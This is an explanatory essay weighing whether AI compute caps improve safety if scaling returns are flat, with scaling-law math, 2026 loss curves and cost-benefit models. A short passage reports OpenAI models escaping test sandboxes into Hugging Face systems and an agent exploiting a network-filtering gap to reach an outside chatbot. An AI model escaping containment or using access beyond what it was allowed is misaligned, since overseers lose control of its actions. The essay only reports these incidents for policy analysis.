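# If AI scaling returns are flat, do compute caps that cost little also buy little safety?

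## What is a compute cap, and what would flat scaling returns mean?

A compute cap is a binding limit on how much calculation, or compute, a developer may put into an AI system. Engineers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition. A cap may apply to one training run, the process that turns an untrained program into a working model, or to all the compute a developer uses. Compute is attractive to limit because it requires chips, buildings and electricity, which an inspector can measure far more easily than ideas.

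Bigger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, so a government that forbids them gives up whatever benefits those models would have brought. Some people reply with the cheap-pause argument, which holds that extra compute now adds very little, so forbidding it sacrifices little. The symmetry objection is that if a larger run would have added hardly any capability, it would also have added hardly any danger, so the cap would improve safety very little.

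Both arguments start from the assumption that scaling returns, meaning the capability a developer gains from more training compute, are flat. People use "flat" to describe quite different situations, and a cap has different effects in each.

### How a language model uses compute

Most of the dispute concerns large language models, whose training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the scoring with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the token's score is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of one half gives a score of 0.69, and one tenth gives 2.30, so lower is better. The average score over all the tokens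 in a test text is the pretraining loss, which researchers also call log-perplexity. The test text should not have been part of the training data.

In reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good results. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes this as the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful and harmless assistant. Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, adds that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage.

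Running the finished model also takes compute, called inference compute, and it takes more when the model reasons at length before answering. Such reasoning raises ability a great deal without changing the loss, which Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, lists among the known weaknesses of loss as a measure. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Anyone who drafts a cap therefore has to specify which compute it counts.

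### Caps, reporting thresholds and pauses

A compute cap requires a developer who reaches it to stop training, whereas a developer who crosses a reporting threshold may continue but owes the authorities information and perhaps some safety work. Articles 51 and 55 of the European Union's AI Act work more like a reporting threshold, because they impose duties but do not forbid anyone to train a bigger model. *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) summarises the articles as setting out when a general-purpose model counts as a systemic risk and what its provider must then do to evaluate and reduce that risk.

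A pause is a compute cap set at the size of the largest training run so far. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, led a push in 2023 for "pausing giant AI experiments". In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes (2023) took this to mean a halt to training models of unprecedented size.

A cap can also be a fixed figure, such as 10^26 FLOP per run (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), and its effect then depends on how much compute developers would otherwise use. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief architect, wrote that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than this to train, in many cases far less, and that these included models that had advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported his statement in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A cap at 10^26 would not have restricted those models,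 whatever the returns to scaling. A cap can therefore burden developers little and prevent little because it is set above the compute they would use, even if returns are not flat.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers limit the loss a model reaches in pretraining instead of the compute used, with loss as a measure they all share. As Cornelißen describes the proposal, no developer would go below a given loss until the ability to understand and monitor models reached a named milestone, such as a successor to today's practice of checking a model's written reasoning. Developers would then move to the next limit. Aubard notes that the post announces no signed agreement and no threshold that the industry has adopted. But Pachocki singles out losses from 0.68 to 0.70, somewhat lower than the roughly 0.76 of one recent OpenAI model,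 and expects new abilities there that would change the field, though he doesn't know which ones.

Unlike a compute cap, a loss limit also covers better training methods. Tenobrus, who works at the evaluation organisation METR but was speaking personally, preferred it to a limit on compute alone for roughly that reason, in a comment reprinted by the blogger thezvi (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. But a developer might deliberately worsen a model's loss score. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives the deliberately silly example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite loss however capable it is. Kaplan worries instead that if only pretraining were limited, labs would turn to reinforcement learning and to finding better training methods.

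### The scaling law

Pretraining loss falls with compute in a fairly regular way, and researchers often describe the pattern with a power law:

L = E + A·C^(−a)

L is the loss, C is the training compute, and E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A and a are positive constants that researchers fit to the results of actual runs. A sets the size of the avoidable loss, L − E, and a sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows. The avoidable loss falls by the same fraction whenever compute grows by the same factor.

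Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining avoidable loss, so the absolute reduction gets smaller each time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that E = 0.5, A = 84.7 and a = 0.0969. Then 10^(−a) is 0.8, so each tenfold increase removes a fifth of the remaining avoidable loss.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Avoidable loss, L − E | Total loss, L | Removed by the last tenfold |
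|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.400 | 0.900 | |
| 10^25 | 0.320 | 0.820 | 0.080 |
| 10^26 | 0.256 | 0.756 | 0.064 |
| 10^27 | 0.205 | 0.705 | 0.051 |
| 10^28 | 0.164 | 0.664 | 0.041 |

The last tenfold increase in compute removes about half as much loss as the first, and it takes a thousand times as many additional operations. Yet the law holds exactly in every row. Someone who plotted the total loss would see the curve flatten and might well conclude that scaling had stopped working.

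Nobody knows the real value of E for the text a given company tests its models on. Cornelißen points out that a small improvement in loss close to this floor could therefore correspond to a large jump.

### From loss to capability

Governments have no interest in loss for its own sake. What a cap forgoes is capability, so the argument needs a second quantity. Write g for the scaling return: the number of capability points that a developer gains from a tenfold increase in training compute, with methods and data unchanged. If developers would otherwise have trained with compute C1, and a cap holds them to C0, the capability forgone is

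g × log10(C1/C0)

provided that g is constant over the range. With g at 8 points and a cap at one hundredth of what developers would have used, that makes 16 points. With g at half a point it makes one.

A common source of capability points is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI derives from a model's results across many benchmarks, or standard tests. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared and the leading labs turned more to reinforcement learning. But such an index has no natural unit, so the spacing between scores depends on modelling assumptions. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, likens it to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase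 in cleverness as going from 85 to 100.

The table above shows how much depends on the spacing. Suppose capability rises in proportion to the loss removed, at 100 points for each whole unit of loss. Successive tenfold increases in compute then yield 8.0, 6.4, 5.1 and 4.1 points, so returns diminish. Now suppose instead that capability rises by 8 points whenever a fifth of the remaining avoidable loss disappears. Then g is 8 in every row, and returns are steady. The models and their training are the same in both cases. Only the conversion from loss to capability differs, and a curve of loss against compute cannot show which conversion is right.

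In practice the two scales are loosely correlated. Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, released from January 2025 to July 2026. A linear formula using only pretraining loss and release date predicted their index scores well. With loss held fixed, the predicted score still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models of the period. On these figures, about half of the improvement came from something other than lower loss. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models.

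### Three situations that people call flat

Returns are flat in the most literal sense when the scaling law itself fails, so that developers add compute but the loss stays well above the curve they fitted to smaller runs. More compute then achieves almost nothing, and g falls to about zero unless some ability improves for another reason. A cap in this region stops only runs that would have produced disappointing results anyway.

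Often, though, the complaint is about money. Suppose g is a steady 8 points per tenfold increase in compute, and a run at today's scale costs $100 million. The next 8 points take a run of about $1 billion, and the 8 after that about $10 billion. Each step yields about a tenth as many points per dollar as the last, but g does not change. A cap in this case forgoes the full 8 points and whatever dangers come with them, and the developer keeps the money it would have spent. If the points were barely worth their price, the net economic loss is small even though the capability forgone is not. This trade-off differs from the one in the previous paragraph, but saying that scaling "isn't worth it any more" makes the two easy to confuse.

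The word also covers a stall in some abilities while others keep improving. In a 2023 post, Byrnes defended "LLM plateau-ism", the view that large language models will level off before they become transformative AI, meaning AI that would radically change the world. In a June 2026 correction, Byrnes stood by the post but said that "plateau" had been a poor choice of word, "born of sloppy thinking". Byrnes compared language models to chess engines, which keep getting much better though nobody expects them to take over the world. Stockfish 18, from 2026, easily beats Stockfish 17, from 2024, which easily beats the 2023 version. Byrnes now thinks the post should have described the view that language models may keep getting better at some things but will always be bad at others, and that those others are important enough to prevent the models from ever becoming transformative.

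Byrnes allows that "plateau" could be defended in one sense. A chess engine that takes an exam of half chess puzzles and half sports trivia will level off at 50%. Any single figure for g comes from an exam like this. Once the engine solves every chess puzzle, its measured return on further improvement is zero, even though next year's version will still beat it at chess. So a low g on a broad index is compatible with rapid progress in one part of what the index covers, and with no progress in a part that matters more.

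### The loss curves of late 2026

Recent measurements do not support the idea that returns to pretraining have gone flat. Pachocki's post of 22 November 2026 gave the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code, which OpenAI had set aside for testing. In Cornelißen's table, the loss is about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models, one of which is at about 0.76. These losses correspond to a typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct next token of 37% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the model at 0.76.

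*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) describes a fit of two straight lines to these figures. In that fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, 7.1 times as fast.

GPT-5.2 came almost three years after GPT-4, and thezvi finds little difference between the two in pretraining. An insider looking at the curve at the end of 2025 could reasonably have called it flat, but within months it was falling faster than ever. OpenAI's models still improved during those three years. Thezvi attributes that progress almost entirely to training after pretraining and the shift to reasoning models, except for GPT-4.5, which was simply larger.

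Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own curve, which also falls. It runs from the first Claude model in 2023 to three unreleased ones from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 reports that the November model has a much lower loss and a markedly higher capability score than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model.

The exact shape of OpenAI's curve is in some doubt. The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that it is an artefact of measurement. thezvi thinks this is unlikely but possible, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. One suspicion is that newer models train more heavily on code, and so do better on a test made of code without being better in general. Ivanov's figures are some evidence against that, since among open-weight models it made little difference whether the test text was code or ordinary web pages. The fall in Anthropic's curve also makes a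 pure artefact less likely, although the two companies' numbers are not directly comparable.

Neither curve gives a value for g, because both plot loss against time, and developers change their methods and data as well as their compute. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Until somebody publishes that chart, outsiders cannot tell how much of the recent fall in loss came from bigger runs. McCandlish's remark about 10^26 FLOP is weak evidence that better methods accounted for much of the improvement at Anthropic, since it does not give the compute of any particular model.

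Flat returns are therefore an assumption, and probably a false one for pretraining at present. It is still worth asking what would follow if returns were flat. If the scaling law is right, pretraining loss has a floor, and the absolute gains must become small at some point even if nothing goes wrong. g could also be low today while models improve quickly, if the improvement comes mostly from methods, which a compute cap does not directly limit. Finally, a government has to decide on a cap before the next large run, and labs, as Kaplan says, rarely share the figures that would help it judge the returns.

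## Why would a cap that costs little also buy little safety?

Written out in full, the cheap-pause argument has six steps:

1. Another tenfold increase in training compute would add very little capability.
2. What people lose under a compute cap is the capability that the forbidden training runs would have added.
3. So a cap would cost very little.
4. More capable AI systems could do grave harm, and a cap makes that harm less likely.
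5. A measure is worth adopting if it costs very little and makes a grave harm less likely.
6. So governments should adopt a cap.

Step 3 does follow from the two before it. The weak point is step 4, which leaves out how much less likely the harm becomes. The symmetry objection fills that gap:

1. Another tenfold increase in training compute would add very little capability.
2. A cap prevents harm only by preventing the capability that the forbidden runs would have added.
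3. A very small gain in capability brings a very small increase in expected harm (the size of each possible harm times its probability, added up).
4. So a cap would prevent very little harm.

The objection and the argument it attacks both start from the premise that returns are flat, so defending that premise doesn't answer the objection. Someone can also accept every step of the objection while believing that present models are extremely dangerous, because a cap on larger runs leaves those models in place.

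The argument that a pause would improve safety while giving up little is appealing largely because it mixes two pictures of the future. People tend to picture next year's model as barely better than this year's when they estimate what a pause would give up, but as able to shut down a power grid when they estimate the harm it would prevent. If the larger run would produce a model that capable, the cap would prevent a great deal of harm, but it would probably give up a great deal of benefit too.

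The symmetry objection applies even to a cap that stops a training run, unlike an older complaint about pauses that sounds similar. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, an account of that year's debate among people worried about AI, reports that most of them expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for the next big run anyway, which made the pause useless. Like a cap set above the compute that developers would use, such a pause neither burdens developers nor adds safety, however steep the returns are.

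### An exchange about a plateau

Two people on the forum LessWrong argued about this in a thread on overhang, the fear that unused chips and methods would pile up during a pause and allow a sudden jump when it ended. One commenter saw a more than 90% chance that the current approach to language models was reaching a plateau. The commenter thought today's AI generalises far less well than the human brain, and said Tesla's driving software had needed more than 10,000 times as much training data as a person and was still not at human level. Progress might require a better network design or a different kind of hardware. In that case, the commenter wrote, a pause on large training runs "can hardly be helpful".

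The commenter saw three possible sources of danger: a greatly improved architecture, greatly improved hardware, and large runs with today's architecture. People worried most about the large runs, which the commenter thought mattered least. The commenter thought a pause on chip factories would be better, because nobody can make up a five-year delay to a factory the way programmers make up lost time. Stopping the large runs could also do harm. Safety advocates would lose credibility if the runs were harmless, and people might feel safe while a more dangerous design appeared elsewhere. Researchers would lose a chance to learn about alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

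The person who replied addressed the alleged damage but not the main claim. They doubted that a government would accidentally push the big labs out of wasteful research and into something more effective. They weren't interested in credibility, which they thought would suffer only after the pause ended. They were generally unconvinced by arguments that an otherwise good measure might make people complacent. They also questioned whether, if larger language models were hitting a wall, anyone would learn much from them that they couldn't learn from existing models.

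That last question applies the symmetry objection in the other direction. If a bigger training run adds little capability, it adds little value and little danger, and probably little for safety researchers to study. Someone who believes in the plateau therefore can't treat the lost lessons as a major drawback of the pause. The commenter answered that experts seemed to have learned a lot from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but those models already existed, so they are poor evidence of what researchers would learn from a run beyond the plateau.

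The reply is weaker on the main claim. The person who replied assumed that stopping the runs is good apart from its side effects, but a plateau puts that in doubt. The commenter compared this to a fire-safety expert who recommends a smoke alarm for the toilet but not for the kitchen. The alarm is cheap and may work well, but fires seldom start in the toilet.

The commenter's own view goes further than the symmetry objection. The commenter wanted society to adopt language models quickly, as a defence against more dangerous AI, and was highly confident that these models did not threaten human survival. If so, the forbidden capability is valuable and nearly harmless, and a cap would give up much value for little safety even if returns were steep. The symmetry objection depends only on the value and the danger shrinking together, whichever is larger.

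### Why the scaling return cancels out

A little algebra makes "shrink together" exact. Let k stand for capability, in points. Let V(k) be the value that people get from AI at that level, and R(k) the harm they should expect from it, both in dollars. Suppose a cap holds compute D tenfold steps below what developers would otherwise have used, so that D = 1 means a tenth as much and D = 2 a hundredth. With a scaling return of g points per tenfold step, the cap forgoes g·D points. If k0 is the level that developers reach under the cap, then

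cost = V(k0 + g·D) − V(k0) ≈ V'·g·D

benefit = R(k0 + g·D) − R(k0) ≈ R'·g·D

Here V' is the value that one more point of capability would add, starting from k0, and R' is the expected harm that it would add. Dividing the benefit by the cost gives

benefit / cost ≈ R' / V'

The ratio of expected harm prevented to value lost doesn't depend on the scaling return, g, or on D. Suppose V' = 100 and R' = 150, in millions of dollars per point, and D = 1. If g is 10, the cap reduces value by $1,000 million and prevents $1,500 million of expected harm. If g is 1, it reduces value by $100 million and prevents $150 million of expected harm. In both cases, the cap prevents $1.50 of expected harm for each dollar of value lost.

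The approximation treats both curves as straight lines between the two levels of capability. For a smooth curve, the error is about half the second derivative (the rate at which the slope changes) times the square of g·D. Halving g therefore cuts the error to a quarter. Flat returns make the approximation more accurate, unless expected harm jumps between those levels.

People disagree enormously about R', and nobody has a reliable figure for V', but g cancels whatever the values of R' and V'. The result also holds for someone who refuses to trade lives off against dollars, because if the scaling return is a tenth as large, a cap loses a tenth as much value and prevents a tenth as much harm.

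On the argument so far, flat returns should not change anyone's mind about the cap. Someone who supported it when g was 10, because R' was larger than V', should still support it when g is 1, and someone who opposed it should still oppose it. Both should care less, because less is at stake. The mistake in the cheap-pause argument is to assume that lower stakes make the cap's benefits larger relative to its costs.

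If a cap costs a hundredth as much because returns to scaling have fallen to a hundredth, it also prevents a hundredth as much harm. The lower cost does make the cap easier to pass. A government that would never accept a cap costing $10 billion may well accept one costing $100 million, and supporters could reasonably take the chance while it lasts. But they would mostly gain a precedent, and its value depends on what governments do with it later.

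### Fixed costs and savings

Some effects of a cap do not pass through capability at all. Governments have to pay inspectors and keep track of chips, and developers have to keep records and prove that they have complied. Call the total of these enforcement and compliance costs F. On the other side, a developer that may not carry out a very large run does not have to pay for it. Call the spending saved S. The full sum is then

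net benefit = g·D·(R' − V') − F + S

V has to mean value before the cost of training, or S would count the same money twice.

Flat returns can change the answer once F and S are included. This example keeps V' = 100, R' = 150 and D = 1, and assumes the cap costs $60 million to run and saves nothing. At g = 10, the net benefit is 500 − 60, or $440 million. At g = 1, it is 50 − 60, a loss of $10 million. The cap stops being worthwhile as returns flatten because the inspectors cost the same while the harm they prevent falls by nine-tenths. Counting F among the costs, each dollar buys about $1.42 of safety in the first case and 94 cents in the second.

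This is the opposite of what the cheap-pause argument suggests. But the effect can go the other way. Suppose that V' = 150 and R' = 100, so that each point of capability does more good than harm, and that the cap saves $20 million more than it costs to run.

| V' | R' | S − F | g | Value forgone | Harm prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 | −60 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 440 |
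| 100 | 150 | −60 | 1 | 100 | 150 | −10 |
| 150 | 100 | 20 | 10 | 1,500 | 1,000 | −480 |
| 150 | 100 | 20 | 1 | 150 | 100 | −30 |
| 150 | 100 | 20 | 0.2 | 30 | 20 | 10 |

(All amounts except g are in millions of dollars, V' and R' per point of capability, and D is 1 throughout.)

This cap is a serious mistake at g = 10, but flatter returns make it marginally worth having at g = 0.2. The harm it prevents also falls, from $1,000 million to $20 million, and is still less than the value forgone. The cap is worth having at g = 0.2 only because it stops people from wasting money. That may be a good reason to adopt it, but it doesn't make the cap a safety policy in any useful sense.

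The answer changes sign where

g = (F − S) / (D·(R' − V'))

which is 1.2 for the cap in the first two rows and 0.4 for the other. If R' exceeds V' and S exceeds F, no positive g makes the cap a bad idea, and if both inequalities are reversed, none makes it a good one. At g = 0 the terms in capability vanish, and all that remains is S − F. With perfectly flat returns, whether to cap training becomes a question of accounting.

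F also depends partly on g. In the debate that Astral Codex Ten describes, Nora Belrose predicted that a pause would drive some developers into illegal labs using hardware abroad, and that the least safety-conscious researchers would move to labs in countries without a pause. Both problems should shrink as g falls, because few people will break the law or change employer to train a model that is hardly better. An inspectorate and a register of chips would cost about the same whatever g is.

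Some of F does not appear in a budget. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that acting too early can entrench ineffective interventions, though it adds that waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. A cap that prevents almost nothing would be an ineffective intervention, and officials who had spent years building it might be reluctant to replace it with something better.

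### How large are the savings?

Companies rarely publish the cost of a single training run, but a rough estimate is possible. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) puts the compute needed for a state-of-the-art model close to 10^27 FLOP and the price of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, at $30,000. Spread over four years of continuous use, the chip costs about 86 cents an hour. If buildings, networking and electricity raise that to $2 an hour, and the chip completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the run takes about 700 million chip-hours and costs about $1.4 billion. A cap at 10^26 FLOP would save nine-tenths of that, or about $1.25 billion. The speed and the hourly rate are assumptions, and the total leaves out salaries, experiments and failed runs, so only the order of magnitude is meaningful.

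The savings do not grow in step with the severity of the cap. If a run costs K dollars and its cost is proportional to its compute, then

S = K·(1 − 10^(−D))

The first tenfold cut in compute saves 90% of the money. The second saves only another 9%, but it gives up as much capability as the first if g is constant. Someone who wants a cap mainly to stop waste should therefore want a mild one, whatever they think about the danger.

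A saving of this size is small beside the industry's plans. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that OpenAI gave investors a compute target of about $600 billion in February and raised it to $856 billion in July. A $1.4 billion run is about 0.16% of the larger figure. That money has to cover many training runs as well as answering users. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that answering 2.5 billion prompts a day takes OpenAI about 10^27 FLOP a year, roughly as much as one frontier training run.

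Chips that a cap frees from training would therefore not stand idle for long. Once a developer has bought them, leaving them idle saves at most the electricity, so it will put them to their next best use. Economists would count the value of that use as the saving. But if that use is another way of making models more capable, the cap has not held capability to the level the formula predicts.

It is also odd to expect a large S when returns are flat. Developers who know that a $1.4 billion run will achieve nothing have no reason to pay for it, so the cap forbids nothing they would have done, and D and S are both zero. For S to be large, developers must intend to go ahead anyway, perhaps because they are mistaken about the returns. Bengio and colleagues describe the hundreds of billions of dollars in announced data-centre investment as a bet that computing power will remain important. A government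 that caps training because returns are flat contradicts people who have bet their own money on the opposite and have seen more of the data.

Competition gives developers another reason to go ahead with a run. A model that is only slightly better may still take customers from a rival, so a run can be profitable even though it adds hardly anything to what society gets from AI. If the rival then does the same, both have spent the money and neither has gained. A cap would work like an agreement between two shops to stop outspending each other on advertising. Competition is the most convincing case for a large S, and it does not require anyone to be wrong about the technology.

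Some savings go to people outside the industry. Bornstein and Bedi want to limit AI compute to save energy, cut emissions and help smaller competitors, and they propose a market in permits like those governments use for air pollution. They cite an estimate that the energy used to train frontier models has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2020. Their system is aimed mostly at running models, not training them, but it is an example of a case for a cap based on S. Flat returns do little to weaken such a case, because it doesn't depend on preventing dangerous capability.

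### What do monitoring and short pauses cost?

Figures for F are even scarcer. The closest published estimate is for a different job, monitoring models for dangerous behaviour. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of the company's new monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that OpenAI has not disclosed what share of its compute it monitors, so outsiders cannot convert the percentage into dollars.

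The 20% figure is a poor guide to the cost of enforcing a cap. This monitoring inspects a model's reasoning, actions and internal activity, so it takes more compute as use grows. An inspector enforcing a cap needs to know how many chips a developer has and how long they ran, which should take far less compute. The figure is more useful for comparing monitoring with a cap. A developer that spends $1 billion on monitored inference would pay about $200 million for the monitoring, which reduces the danger from existing models. A cap on larger runs does not.

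OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are the closest thing to a test of how much a company loses by stopping. In July, OpenAI models being tested for offensive hacking skills escaped their sandbox, a closed test environment, and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. The company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the work of meeting its new security standards, not from the pause alone.

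The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent used a gap in network filtering to reach a public chatbot outside its sandbox, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI halted training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its latest models, while ChatGPT and the company's public services ran as usual. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company expected to "hit pause" again as other problems emerged. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident of having additional safeguards.

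OpenAI has given no dollar figure for either pause. OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI" (quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, 2026). A competitive cost is a loss of position relative to rivals, and the rivals gain most of what OpenAI loses. A cap on every developer would remove much of that loss, so the cost a company reports from pausing alone is an overestimate of what a general cap would cost society.

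The remark is also weak evidence that returns to training were not flat, because losing training that would have added nothing should hardly have hurt. But evaluation also stopped, and that alone could have delayed products.

Other costs would arise even with flat returns. 北京商报 reports that OpenAI will not restart the run in which the September incident occurred, so at least some of the compute already spent on it is lost. A cap that governments announced in advance would avoid that kind of waste. OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). Delaying a release forgoes the model's value during the delay and saves none of the money spent training it.

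OpenAI's two-week pause was tiny when measured in tenfold steps of compute. If the compute in the largest runs grows fivefold a year, which is 0.7 of a tenfold step, a two-week delay amounts to a D of about 0.027. With g at 8 points, the delay forgoes about a fifth of a point, and according to the symmetry objection it also prevents only a fifth of a point's worth of danger. But OpenAI paused to gain time to strengthen its safeguards, and the formula leaves out that benefit.

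Longer pauses raise a harder question. In *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, posted to the Effective Altruism Forum on 1 September, Guthmann (2026) asks how much lower economic growth and capability growth would be one year or five years after frontier training stopped, having seen no great analysis of the question. In the scenario, anyone can download a model at the level of Fable or Astra when the pause begins. Teams may still adjust the model each year with perhaps a hundredth of its original training compute and improve the software around it, and companies may reorganise their work to make better use of it.

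An answer would help a lot in estimating V'·g·D, the cost side of the objection. Guthmann's set-up also avoids a common exaggeration, since a cap on new training does not take away what people can still get out of existing models. The corresponding question about R' is harder still, because answering it means estimating the expected harm from models nobody has built.

### What the objection assumes

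The cancellation of g depends on six assumptions:

1. Governments know the scaling return, and it is low. If it might be high, they have to weigh that possibility too.
2. Expected harm rises smoothly with capability, so a small gain cannot carry a model past a danger threshold.
3. Useful and dangerous abilities lie on one scale, so the same g multiplies both V' and R'.
4. Developers cannot make up for the missing training compute by other routes, such as better methods or longer reasoning.
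5. The time that a cap provides does nothing for safety research, so R stays the same function of capability throughout.
6. Adopting a cap now makes no difference to what governments can do later.

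## What if nobody knows whether returns are flat?

The symmetry objection treats the scaling return, g, as known, but governments don't know it, and developers learn it only by training models. A supporter of the cap can therefore give up the claim that returns are flat and defend the cap as insurance in case they aren't. The supporter can argue that the cap costs almost nothing if scaling has stalled, and that it stops a dangerous model if the experts who announced the plateau were wrong.

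### Is the premium really small?

Suppose there is an 80% chance that g is 1 and a 20% chance that it is 10. As before, V' is 100, R' is 150 and the cap prevents one tenfold increase in compute.

| | Flat, g = 1 (80%) | Steep, g = 10 (20%) | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value forgone ($ million) | 100 | 1,000 | 280 |
| Harm prevented ($ million) | 150 | 1,500 | 420 |

The expected cost is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 1,000, or $280 million, and the same calculation for the harm avoided gives $420 million. The ratio of benefit to cost is still 1.5, as it was when g was known. The steep state accounts for about 71% of both the expected cost (200 out of 280) and the expected benefit (300 out of 420). The supporter has combined the flat state's cost with the steep state's benefit, but the cap costs little only in the flat state, where it is nearly useless.

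The cap differs from ordinary insurance because its cost rises tenfold in exactly the case where it improves safety. A homeowner pays the same premium whether or not the house burns down.

The $60 million running cost from the earlier example is closer to a real insurance premium, because it is the same in both states. At that cost, the cap loses $10 million if g = 1 and gains $440 million if g = 10. A government certain that g was 1 should refuse the cap, and one that saw more than about a 2% chance of g = 10 should accept it. This is a reasonable argument for insurance, but it works only if R' is larger than V'. The expected net benefit also depends only on the average value of g, which is 2.8. A government that knew g was 2.8 would expect the same net benefit, $80 million, so uncertainty alone does not break the symmetry.

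### When uncertainty does favour a cap

The average gain is enough only if value and harm both rise linearly with capability. Suppose value remains $100 million a point, but harm grows with the square of the capability gain, g, so that the larger run adds 15·g² million dollars of expected harm. That harm is still $1,500 million at g = 10, but only $15 million at g = 1.

A government that put the average g of 2.8 into the formula would expect the cap to prevent about $118 million of harm, at a cost of $280 million, and would reject it. But it should average the harms, not the values of g:

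0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 1,500 = 312

The cap now prevents $312 million of expected harm at a cost of $280 million. About $194 million of the prevented harm comes from the variance of g, because the average of g² is the square of the average of g, 7.84, plus the variance, 12.96.

This case for a cap differs from the cheap-pause argument. If returns turn out to be flat, the government will have given up $100 million to prevent $15 million of harm. The cap is worth having only because returns may not be flat, and only if the chance of the steep state is above about 14.5%.

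But value may curve upwards too, since a much better model might find a cure for a disease rather than just write slightly better emails. If value is 10·g², the expected value forgone is $208 million, and the ratio of harm prevented to value forgone is 312/208, or 1.5 again. For the ratio to rise, harm has to curve upwards more than value does, or value has to level off while harm keeps rising in a straight line. If only the first three points of capability were worth anything, for example, the expected cost would fall from $280 million to $140 million, and the cap would still prevent $420 million of expected harm.

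One reason to treat the two differently is that some losses are irreversible. People who miss a useful model because of a cap can often have it a few years later, but extinction is permanent and also destroys everything that people would have gained afterwards. Delay can cause permanent losses too, as when a patient dies before a treatment arrives. Irreversibility alone makes the harm larger but doesn't bend the curve. The curve bends if small gains in capability mostly bring harm that people can repair, and only large gains make permanent harm possible.

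### How much risk is extra wealth worth?

The other reason is that extra wealth matters less to people who are already rich. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) uses this to ask how large a risk of human extinction would be worth taking for faster growth. He starts with an observation close to the symmetry objection, that AI is most likely to be dangerous in the same world where it raises living standards enormously.

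In the simpler of two models, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. Jones admits that the risk figure is made up. People should go on using the AI until

value of a year of life / a year's consumption = growth rate / extinction risk

The left side is about 6 in the United States today, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year. The right side is 10. The left side rises as people get richer, at a rate that depends on γ, a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and people should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling, and they should stop after 4.5 years, having become 57% richer and accepted a 4% risk.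 If the extinction risk is 2% a year, the right side is only 5, so they shouldn't start at all.

The symmetry objection holds exactly in this model. If AI brings a tenth of the growth and a tenth of the risk, the right side is still 10. People should stop at the same level of wealth, after running the same total risk, but they take ten times as long to get there.

In the second model, AI is a single gamble. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the largest one-off risk of extinction worth accepting for different benefits from AI.

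| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
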